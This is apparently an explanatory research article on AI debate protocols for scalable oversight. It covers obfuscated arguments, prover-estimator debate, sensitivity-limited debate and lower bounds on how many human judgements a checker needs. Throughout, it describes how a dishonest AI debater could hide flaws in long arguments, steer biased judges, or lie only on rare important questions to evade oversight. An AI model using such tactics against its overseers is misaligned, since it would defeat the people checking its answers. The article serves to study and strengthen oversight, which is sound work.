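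This works only if Bob can produce questions together with their answers, and Alice cannot distinguish them from the questions that come up in real debates. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, Alice might notice and admit ignorance only on the planted questions.

Planting works for factoring and for several standard puzzles in which Bob can choose the solution first and build the question around it. One such puzzle is to find a group of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. Bob picks the group and adds the missing links.

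Bob cannot feasibly plant an answer to some questions about cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Suppose the question gives a string x and asks for a string w such that hashing the two together produces all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would have to find a suitable w, which is as hard as answering the question. Planting is easy if the question may ask for any output, because Bob can pick x and w at random, compute their hash, and then give x and ask for a w that produces that hash.

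Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered requiring every type of question to appear as often as its opposite. For example, one question might ask for a route between two points that is no longer than a given length, and its opposite for a longer route. Bob could draw any route at random, and it would answer one of the two questions. Fast methods exist for finding the shortest route, but finding a long one that never visits the same point twice is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The requirement would therefore force the debaters to answer questions that are too hard for them.

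Another reader objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". Alice might know the factors of the original number but not those of Bob's, so failing to factor Bob's number wouldn't prove that she was lying about the original. The protocol's designers agreed that it would need a way to show that the two questions are similarly difficult, and said they didn't know how to make it work.

Later protocols from Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. have one debater give probabilities, or limit how sensitive an argument may be to small errors, instead of using planted answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an area of active research.

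### Evidence from people and models

There is little experimental evidence on how often obfuscated arguments would decide real debates. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had written some and reviewed them, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. She didn't think the results should necessarily convince other people. The team also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. People may not be naturally good at the strategy, and AI models might be better at it.

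A short literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that looks for obfuscated arguments in debates between models. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) comes closest. It trained small language models to debate questions about long reading passages. One model split a claim into parts, and the other estimated the probability that each part was true.

Training hardly changed the first model's behaviour, and the second model's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In one sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou wanted to know whether this kind of debate resists obfuscation, but they kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Because the models didn't learn to debate competently, the results don't show whether a competent debater could exploit obfuscation or defend against it. Guan and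 Hou suggest getting training to work reliably before testing the models on deep argument trees with hidden flaws.

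## Debates in which one side estimates probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. He may know this roughly even if he cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't do this, so she gains almost nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the protocol in June 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected their definition of an argument robust enough for it.

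### How a round works

Before the first round, Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A trusted random source draws "true" with Bob's probability and "false" otherwise, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
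2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. His probability for each one may depend on the answers to those before it.
4. The random source draws an answer to every sub-claim from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator combines them into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

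If Alice said "too low", her payoff for the round is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the round's stake. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

Suppose Bob says there is a 20% chance that caffeine improves learning, but his probabilities for the individual studies imply a 90% chance. If Alice said that 20% was too low, she gains 0.7 times the stake on average. Her gain depends only on whether Bob's answers are consistent with each other. Humans judge only the one sub-claim that remains after the last split, and Alice gains from any error in Bob's probability for it.

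The stakes grow by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 4 and ten splits, the initial reward is 4⁻¹¹, the first round's stake is 4⁻¹⁰, and the stake on the final human judgement is 1.

### One false sub-claim among a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 1,000 sub-claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Here he instead gives each sub-claim a 1/1,000 probability of being false, or 1/q if there are q sub-claims.

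Alice now has to pick a sub-claim and bet on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she bets that his 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. The first happens 999 times as often as the second, so her average gain is zero. Betting "too high" swaps the gains and losses, so it also averages zero. If she knew which sub-claim was false, she could bet "too high" on it and gain 0.999, but then the argument would not be obfuscated. In the factoring example, Bob can likewise spread his doubt over the intervals without finding a factor.

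Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the author probably doesn't know either.

Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims must also be consistent with his probability for the claim above them. He gave Alice's claim a probability of zero because he knows it is false. If the random source drew the 1,000 answers independently, they would all come out true about 37% of the time, and Alice could win by saying that zero was too low. Bob may therefore let each probability depend on earlier answers. With four sub-claims, he gives the first a 1/4 chance of being false. If it comes out true, he gives the second a 1/3 chance, then the third 1/2, and then says the fourth is certainly false. Once one comes out false, he says the rest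 are true.

Exactly one answer is then always false, and each sub-claim still has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. This 1/4 is the sub-claim's marginal probability of being false. Its conditional probability is its chance of being false given the earlier answers, which for the fourth sub-claim is either 0 or 1.

### How much small errors can matter

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 1,000 sub-claims are true, he can still call the conclusion false and give each sub-claim a 1/1,000 chance of being false. Alice knows that he is lying, but each probability is off by only 0.001, so she has little to gain from disputing any one of them.

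An honest prover therefore needs an argument in which a large error about the conclusion forces a noticeable error about some sub-claim. Let z* be the correct answers to the q sub-claims, z the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and M the aggregator. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every error rate ε,

P(zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every sub-claim i implies P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

An argument is more robust when ρ is smaller. In an example from Li and colleagues, ρ is 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the studies support the claim. The caffeine review is such a case, since at least 50 of its 200 favourable verdicts must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each verdict is wrong with probability at most ε, then on average at most 200ε of them are wrong, so the probability that at least 50 are wrong is at most 200ε/50, or 4ε.

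Bob can reach this limit by making the errors happen together. He divides the 200 studies into four groups of 50 and, with probability 4ε, picks one group at random and calls all its studies false. His answer about each study is then wrong with probability ε, but his answer about the majority is wrong with probability 4ε.

| An argument with 300 sub-claims | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
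|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and all are | 1 | 300 |
| A majority must be true, and 151 are | 1 | 151 |
| A majority must be true, and 200 are | 50 | 4 |
| A majority must be true, and all are | 150 | 2 |

Scientists already make a similar check when they pool studies. In a sensitivity analysis, they leave out one study at a time and see how much the overall result changes. The definition of ρ is stricter because it allows many studies to be wrong together. The quantity ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory.

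### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

With a stable argument, Bob cannot escape by keeping up a lie. Suppose ρ = 4 and there are two splits, so that the initial reward is 1/64 and the stakes that follow are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The original claim is true, but Bob gives it only 20%, an error of 0.8. He has three choices about when to stop lying:

- If he is honest about the first set of sub-claims, the verdict comes out true and Alice gains 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05.
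- If he lies there to stay consistent, at least one of his probabilities must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.2. Alice picks that sub-claim, and if he is honest at the next split, she gains 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05.
- If he lies to the end, his probability for the last sub-claim is still off by at least 0.05, and human judgement gives Alice 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

Bob's error can shrink by a factor of four at each split, but the stake grows by the same factor, so waiting doesn't help him. His lie lowered Alice's initial reward by only 0.8/64, or 0.0125.

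This is why the protocol is complete, meaning that if the decomposition is ρ-stable and Alice can answer every sub-claim, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least ρ^−(d+1) after d splits, whatever Bob does and however much computation he has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow each of these two conditions to fail on a small fraction γ of questions, and the guarantee then holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

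### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

Against a dishonest Alice, giving every sub-claim the same probability isn't always enough. She might know that the flaw probably lies among the older studies, for example, and bet on those. Bob needs probabilities that leave her with no profitable bet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can have them by describing a way to build them:

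1. Start by treating every combination of true and false answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, based on Alice's strategy, that tells Bob's probabilities from the true answers. For example, he might give 90% to the sub-claims she calls overestimated when only 70% of them are true.
3. Shift his probabilities in the direction that makes this test less successful.
4. Repeat until no such test shows an average difference larger than a small number δ.

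The shifts are steps of online gradient descent, a standard method for correcting a sequence of predictions. The number of steps is at most proportional to 2^(2q)/δ² and doesn't depend on how many weights the debaters' neural networks have. The 2^(2q) arises because q sub-claims have 2^q possible combinations of answers. Bob's finished strategy applies these shifts, consulting Alice's strategy as it goes, and never has to solve the sub-claims.

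Alice's bets are among the tests. If they earned her more than about δ, they would distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, and the construction would have continued. Her payoff therefore comes almost entirely from the initial reward, which depends on how often her original answers are right.

The soundness guarantee is that if Alice answers a share c of questions correctly, some Bob can keep her average payoff at or below c × ρ^−(d+1) + η, where η is as small as his computation allows. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as possible.

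Soundness doesn't require stability. However fragile or obfuscated Alice's argument is, the construction gives Bob probabilities that she can't profitably bet against, so she gains nothing by arguing for a false claim. Without stability, though, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward for a true claim, which makes the protocol less useful.

Nobody can run this construction in practice, because step 2 needs the correct answers, and finding them may take exponential computation. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find one.

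### The price of a small margin

To penalise dishonesty, η must be well below the honest prover's margin of ρ^−(d+1). With ρ = 4 and ten splits, that margin is 4⁻¹¹, or 1/4,194,304. If η is a tenth of this, the proof requires δ = η/21, so Bob's probabilities must match the truth to within about one part in 880 million on every test.

Leaving out constant factors, the proof gives Bob a circuit of

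q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

gates, where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. For 12 sub-claims per split and a 1,000-bit question, this is about 10³² gates. The whole tree has only 12¹⁰ leaves, or about 62 billion, so checking every leaf would be far cheaper. Putting all 300 caffeine studies under one claim would make the factor 2^(3q) equal to 2⁹⁰⁰.

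A trained model might do much better than this bound, because it doesn't have to start from uniform probabilities. But the bound grows quickly with depth. Since η shrinks with the margin, each further level of splitting multiplies the bound by about ρ², which is 16 for ρ = 4, while the tree grows by a factor of q. In that case, the bound can fall below the computation needed to check the whole tree only if each claim splits into more than 16 sub-claims and the tree is very deep.

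The small margin also makes it hard to tell whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if training fails. The last column below gives the number of debates needed to reduce the standard error of this average to half the margin, assuming that payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, that ρ = 4, and that each split has 12 sub-claims.

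| Splits | Leaves in the tree | Honest margin | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,728 | 1/256 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 1/4,096 | 670,000 |
| 10 | 62 billion | 1/4,194,304 | 700 billion |

Training as a whole needs this many debates, but each question does not, because the debates can cover many different questions. Multiplying all the payoffs by a million wouldn't reduce the number needed, because the variation would grow by the same factor. Training looks feasible with three splits but not with ten, unless the payoffs vary far less than in this example.

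### What the correction changed

The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities. It considered only cases where each of Bob's probabilities was within ε of the truth, regardless of the earlier answers. It also required ρ to be below one, so that errors would shrink on the way up the tree.

The caffeine review with ε = 0.1 shows what this definition does not cover. If every supporting study has at most a 10% chance of being called false, whatever answers came before, then on average at most 20 of the 200 are called false. Reaching 50 is almost impossible, so the majority is very unlikely to be wrong. But suppose that, with probability 0.4, Bob picks one of the four groups of 50 at random and calls every study in it false. Each study still has only a 10% chance of being called false, but the majority is wrong 40% of the time. Once one study in the chosen group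 is called false, the rest are certain to be called false too. Those conditional probabilities are far from the truth, so the definition does not apply to this case, even though Alice would find no study with a marginal error above 10%.

The corrected version limits the marginal probabilities instead, as in the formula above. In its completeness proof, Alice computes the marginal probability of every sub-claim and picks the one furthest from the truth. Now ρ can be greater than one, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ to compensate.

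The repaired result is weaker. In the first version, the margin was supposed to be about 1/n for an n-bit question, with a suitable choice of tree width and depth. The corrected margin depends on ρ and the depth, and Alice has to find an argument for which both are small.

### Does this solve obfuscated arguments?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a little misleading.

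Her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano, where long, fragile, honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can answer either kind by giving each sub-claim a small chance of being false. Alice then has little to gain, so the honest argument fails along with the obfuscated one.

Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition no longer excludes these arguments, but their honest margin is very small. If all q sub-claims must be true at every split, ρ equals q and the margin is q^−(d+1), which is smaller than the q^−d chance of finding a single false leaf by picking a leaf at random.

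Geoffrey Irving replied that he agreed. He said the team hoped to see more debate experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The post had also said that the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments.

Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to build or because most things a debater knows have a compact and stable argument. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated examples, but perhaps they are uncommon. She wrote that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. She thought debate might also work under a protocol that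 detects when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested testing how often stable arguments exist. A judge would decide whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking the steps would not show which proof was the textbook's. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

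### Making an argument stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that independent evidence can make a fragile argument stable. They replace each question put to a human judge with many questions, each about a separate piece of evidence for the same answer, and take the majority answer. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

For voting to create stability safely, each piece of evidence must point to the right answer with high probability, even given the answers on all the other pieces. If the pieces share a source of error, such as a corrupt database, the vote will look stable and still be wrong. The protocol then correctly determines which answer most of the evidence supports, but people wanted to know which answer is right. Safety does not depend on stability in the original protocol, but it depends on independence once voting is used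 to create that stability. The debate cannot check independence, so the judge has to know about it from some other source.

Alice must also be able to answer the sub-claims. Irving explained that this condition rules out a mathematical trick. One can rewrite any computation in an encoded form that supplies plenty of independent evidence for every step, but an AI system might be unable to answer questions about the encoded version.

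### Averages, and a moving opponent

The guarantees concern Alice's average payoff over many questions, so they don't ensure the right outcome in any particular debate. If she lies on 1% of questions, the soundness bound lowers her payoff by only 1% of the honest margin, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ in the example with ten splits. If η is a tenth of the margin, she could be wrong on nearly 10% of questions before the bound guarantees any loss. A prover that was dishonest only on a rare but important kind of question would have very little reason to change.

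Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, because the construction fixes hers first and then searches for probabilities that she can't beat. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy knowing that a follower (Bob) will choose the best response to it. Suppose stability and Alice's ability to answer the sub-claims each fail on at most 1% of questions, η is 1% of the honest margin, and neither player could gain more than another 1% of that margin by switching strategy. The corrected proof then shows that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

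Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates for Bob for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt before she changes again. Guan and Hou followed this pattern in the experiment described earlier, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. They attribute the prover's failure to learn to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, not just to small models. That conclusion seems too strong, because their largest model had 8 billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they trained the estimator to match labels from a stronger language model instead of using the protocol's own payoffs.

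The theory also assumes that Bob knows everything Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob might need access to Alice's reasoning. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Another reader asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one people see, so she could steer the debate towards claims they misjudge. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, and said that such a bias could make the answer unsafe even if people judged every branch of the tree.

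Li and colleagues consider Bob's dependence on Alice a practical weakness as well as a theoretical one. They think training is much more stable when each debater has a single strategy that works against every opponent.

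## Debates that reject arguments too sensitive to single errors

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives each debater one strategy that works against every opponent. Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but now commits to an answer for each. Bob works out how easily errors in her answers could change the conclusion. He gives no probabilities and doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. If the conclusion could change too easily, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her sub-claims at random, and the debate continues on that one.

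### How a round works

The debaters agree beforehand on the aggregator and on a limit ρ for the sensitivity of each split. Alice answers the original question, and each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each one is true. She loses if the aggregator, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
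3. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, the judge answers the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

In the caffeine review, Alice might say that 200 of the 300 studies are sound and support the claim. The sensitivity of this split is 4, the same as its ρ in prover-estimator debate. Bob draws one of the 200, perhaps study 41, and Alice splits her claim about it into ten criteria. Failing any one of them would disqualify the study, so this split has a sensitivity of 10, and Alice loses unless the limit is at least 10. If it is, Bob draws one criterion, and the judge decides whether study 41 meets it, which is one question out of 3,000.

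Obfuscated arguments usually fail at step 2. In the factoring example, Alice claims that none of a million intervals contains a factor. A wrong answer about any one interval would overturn her conclusion, so the sensitivity is a million, and Bob wins without finding a factor.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the aggregator's verdict. For example, suppose Alice says that three studies each support a claim, and the aggregator follows the majority. Reversing one answer would not change the verdict, but reversing two or three would, so the sensitive sets are the three pairs of studies and the set of all three.

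To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each sensitive set B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For any one sub-claim, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is the largest total that the weights can reach:

fbs = max Σ w(B), where, for every sub-claim i, the weights of the sets containing i add up to at most 1.

With three studies, Bob can give each pair a weight of 1/2. Each study belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to 1, and the total weight of all three pairs is 1.5.

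This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the conditions on it are weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight t(i) on each sub-claim instead of each set:

fbs = min Σ t(i), where, for every sensitive set B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1/2 on each of the three studies meets this condition and also adds up to 1.5, so both solutions are optimal. Bob draws sub-claims in proportion to the dual weights, so he draws each study with probability 1/3. If Alice is wrong about the majority, she is wrong about at least two of the three studies, so Bob draws a study she is wrong about with probability at least 2/3, which equals 1/1.5.

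Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals the number of positions that a randomised checker must read to confirm that an input matches the one it expects, or at least gives the same result. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, describe a checker that reads each position with a probability based on the dual weights and rejects if it finds a mismatch. Bob uses the weights similarly, but he picks one position and debates it.

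Now suppose 50 papers out of 99 support a claim. Reversing any one of the 50 overturns the majority, so each is a sensitive set by itself and needs a dual weight of 1. The other 49 get no weight, because an error about one of them could only strengthen the majority. The sensitivity is therefore 50. If Alice is lying, only one of the 50 papers may be unsound, and Bob would have to check all of them to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him win by pointing out the narrow margin instead.

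An argument whose n steps must all be true has a sensitivity of n, because an error in any one step would make it fail. However, sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the aggregator. If she claims that a 1,000-step proof fails and that only step 7 is wrong, then step 7 is the only sensitive set and the sensitivity is 1. She can therefore give a robust refutation of a fragile argument.

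The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the conclusion about caffeine needs both a majority of the 300 studies and a sound database of exam results. The database gets a weight of 1 and each of the 200 favourable studies gets 1/50, for a total of 5. Bob checks the database one time in five and otherwise draws one of the favourable studies.

These examples are easy to solve because the studies are interchangeable. With an arbitrary aggregator, Bob might have to consider all 2⁹⁹ subsets of 99 sub-claims. Li and colleagues assume a simple aggregator that all parties can agree on. In practice, Bob would also have to be able to describe its sensitive sets without listing them.

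### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. The aggregator gives the wrong verdict from her answers but would give the right one from the true answers, so reversing her answers in B reverses the verdict. This makes B a sensitive set, so its dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

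If it does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer is at least ρ^−d. If she is still defending one, the judge rules against her. She can't avoid this by putting her errors in unlikely places, because she commits to her answers before Bob draws.

A tree of width 99 and depth 3 has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4, each run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. With 190 runs, which need about 190 human answers, the probability of catching a lie is at least 1 − (63/64)^190, or about 95%.

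The figures below are for trees of this size in which every split is of the same kind.

| Alice's answers to 99 sub-claims | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, all 99 true | 1.98 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| Majority needed, 66 true | 3.88 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| Majority needed, 60 true | 5.45 | 1 in 162 | 485 |
| Majority needed, 50 true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
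| All needed, all 99 true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

In the last row, the judge would do better to read every leaf once, because separate runs can draw the same leaf again. Splitting a conjunctive argument differently doesn't help either. A single split into 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024, while ten rounds of halving have a sensitivity of 2 each, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, also 1,024. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the earlier protocol, Barnes wrote that stability trades off against compactness. She thought the important factor is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest.

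When the splits differ, their sensitivities multiply. Each run on the caffeine review has at least a 1/(4 × 10) probability of catching a false majority, so 119 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. That number is close to the 110 judgement calls a judge would need to make to check 11 random studies in full.

The new protocol mainly reduces the debaters' work. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the tree of 970,299 leaves by asking a person a single question, but the debaters would have to work through every leaf. In each of the new protocol's 190 runs, Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, for a total of about 56,000 answers. She has to know these answers without exploring the tree below each sub-claim.

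The calculation also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge gets a random 1% of leaves wrong, an honest Alice has only a 15% chance of winning all 190 runs. The judge could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for an honest one. Telling the two apart with about a 5% risk of error in each direction takes 800 to 900 runs.

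### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can work with far fewer questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers, and can exchange any messages with Alice. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, then any checker that asks at most m questions about a true claim accepts some false version of it almost as often. The two acceptance probabilities differ by at most m/ρ^d.

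An adversary constructs the false version, knowing how often the checker asks each question when the claim is true. At the first split, the weights w(B) of the sensitive sets sum to at least ρ, and the sets containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. If the adversary picks a sensitive set at random in proportion to these weights, each sub-claim is in it with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions concern the chosen set, so some sensitive set receives at most that share.

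The adversary then repeats this within each sub-claim of that set and continues down the tree, ending with a set of leaves that receives at most 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions. Reversing the human answers to these leaves makes the original claim false. Alice behaves exactly as she did when the claim was true, so the checker can detect the change only by asking about one of these leaves, which happens with probability at most m/ρ^d.

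For example, the adversary can divide the 200 favourable caffeine studies into four groups of 50. At least one group gets no more than a quarter of the checker's questions, and the adversary makes every study in that group unsound. In a conjunctive argument, the adversary puts the error in the step that the checker is least likely to ask about.

If the sensitivity is 4 at each of three splits, a checker that accepts every true claim and at most 5% of false ones needs at least 0.95 × 64 ≈ 61 questions. The protocol needs about 190, roughly three times that minimum. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because the lower bound applies to each individual tree, not just to the hardest tree of a given size. They note that earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan implies the same growth with ρ^d.

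The lower bound also includes every time Bob consults human judgement, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks only one question.

### What a better protocol would have to use

The lower bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all 99 leaves of a conjunctive argument contained the same question, the judge would need to answer it only once. Real questions are often related but not identical. For instance, many of the caffeine studies might use the same exam, so a judge who finds that the exam is sound learns something about each of those studies.

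It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the adversary can reverse some answers and leave all the others unchanged. But people's answers are related to each other. For example, someone who accepts a six-week trial as long enough will also accept a seven-week one. A protocol that used such regularities could rule out many of the adversary's false versions of human judgement without asking about them.

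Li and colleagues suggest looking for another way to relax the closed-box assumption, since nobody can read the code of human judgement. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps to exploit her computational limits. In the proof, Alice can defend the false version exactly as she would defend the true one, but a real model might not be able to do so consistently.

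Assumptions about human judgement have a drawback, however. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that researchers want guarantees that hold for any oracle because they don't know what capabilities future AI systems will have. Efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations with an oracle, so Guan and colleagues also restrict their results to computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers.

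### Comparison with estimating probabilities

The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average over many. This requires the developer to run about 190 debates on each question when ρ = 4 and there are three levels, whereas the older protocol can spread its training debates over many questions.

Bob's job is also much easier than in prover-estimator debate, where the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10⁸⁹ when each claim has 99 sub-claims. In the new protocol, he needs only the aggregator and Alice's answers, so it doesn't matter if Alice knows more about the subject than he does. For a majority vote, a few lines of code could calculate the weights and make the draw.

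Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. For Bob, this is true only approximately and only over many runs. In a single run, a dishonest Alice might have a 63 in 64 chance of winning, and if Bob happened to know where the lie was, he would do better to go straight to it.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice only if she has a robust argument for the truth. If all her true arguments are fragile, she is certain to lose if she presents one. But a made-up argument with plenty of false supporting evidence could pass the sensitivity check and survive 190 runs up to 5% of the time. A developer could remove her incentive to make up an argument by letting her decline to answer, provided that the penalty for declining is sufficiently smaller than the penalty for losing.

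### Which real arguments are robust enough

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural when the evidence depends on imprecise human judgement. If 50 papers support a view and 49 don't, a researcher has little reason to say that the literature supports it, because reasonable people will disagree about the quality of at least one of the 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same case for distrusting fragile arguments, and expect ρ to be small in areas such as empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence.

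Some published conclusions depend on very few data points. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) looked for small parts of a data set whose removal would change a study's conclusion. In a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), removing 15 households out of more than 16,500 in an influential microcredit trial gives a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Other results in the economics papers that Broderick and colleagues examined held up when they removed 5% or 10% of the data.

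Broderick and colleagues found that a conclusion can be fragile even with a large sample, small standard errors, a correct statistical model and no extreme outliers. This happens when the effect is small relative to the noise in the data.

These percentages set upper limits on sensitivity. Suppose each sub-claim is that one household's record is valid, and the analysis leaves out invalid records. If removing up to 5% of the records never changes the conclusion, we can show that the sensitivity is below 20 by giving every record equal weight. If removing up to 10% never changes it, the same weights show that the sensitivity is below 10.

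A conclusion that depends on a single record may still have low sensitivity. If only one household's record could change the conclusion, Bob can give it a high weight and check it often. Sensitivity is high when a small error in any of many separate places would change the conclusion. The Mexican result could therefore be suitable for debate if its sensitive sets are concentrated in a few households.

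Finding those households can be difficult. Testing every way of removing four observations from 400 means running the analysis more than a billion times, which would take over 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues instead use a fast approximation to choose which observations to remove. If rerunning the analysis without them changes the conclusion, this proves the conclusion is fragile. If the conclusion doesn't change, removing some other small set might still overturn it. Bob would have the same problem if the aggregator were a statistical analysis of this kind.

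Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but treat them as less likely to apply to other populations. The debate protocol has no such intermediate verdict.

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the idea that fragile arguments should be distrusted. A valid proof of 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, but each step follows exactly from earlier ones, so imprecise human judgement is no reason to doubt the proof.

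The claim that a program never deletes the wrong file is similarly sensitive to single errors, because it must hold for every possible input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a debater could defend code with a wide range of tests, which together support it even if no single test is conclusive. Such tests can robustly support the claim that the program works on most inputs, but an attacker needs only one input on which it fails.

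Having several proofs of the same theorem helps less than one might expect. Mathematicians are often more confident in a theorem they can reach by independent routes, and *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) uses Bayes' theorem to show why this can be rational. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) models mathematical belief as a network of claims with many supporting paths. It also warns that when a result seems obviously true, people may overlook gaps in its proof. They did so for a long time with a theorem about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a solid.

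Suppose a theorem has three proofs of 100 steps each, any one of which is enough. All three fail only if each contains a false step. The 300 steps can form 100 separate groups of three, each with one step from every proof, so the sensitivity is 100, the same as for a single proof. Independent honest mistakes will rarely spoil all three proofs, but a dishonest Alice can put a false step in each one.

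Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. Once a program has checked a proof, the debate can treat it as a single reliable leaf, so the proof's individual steps, even if there are 1,000 of them, no longer add to the argument's sensitivity to single errors.

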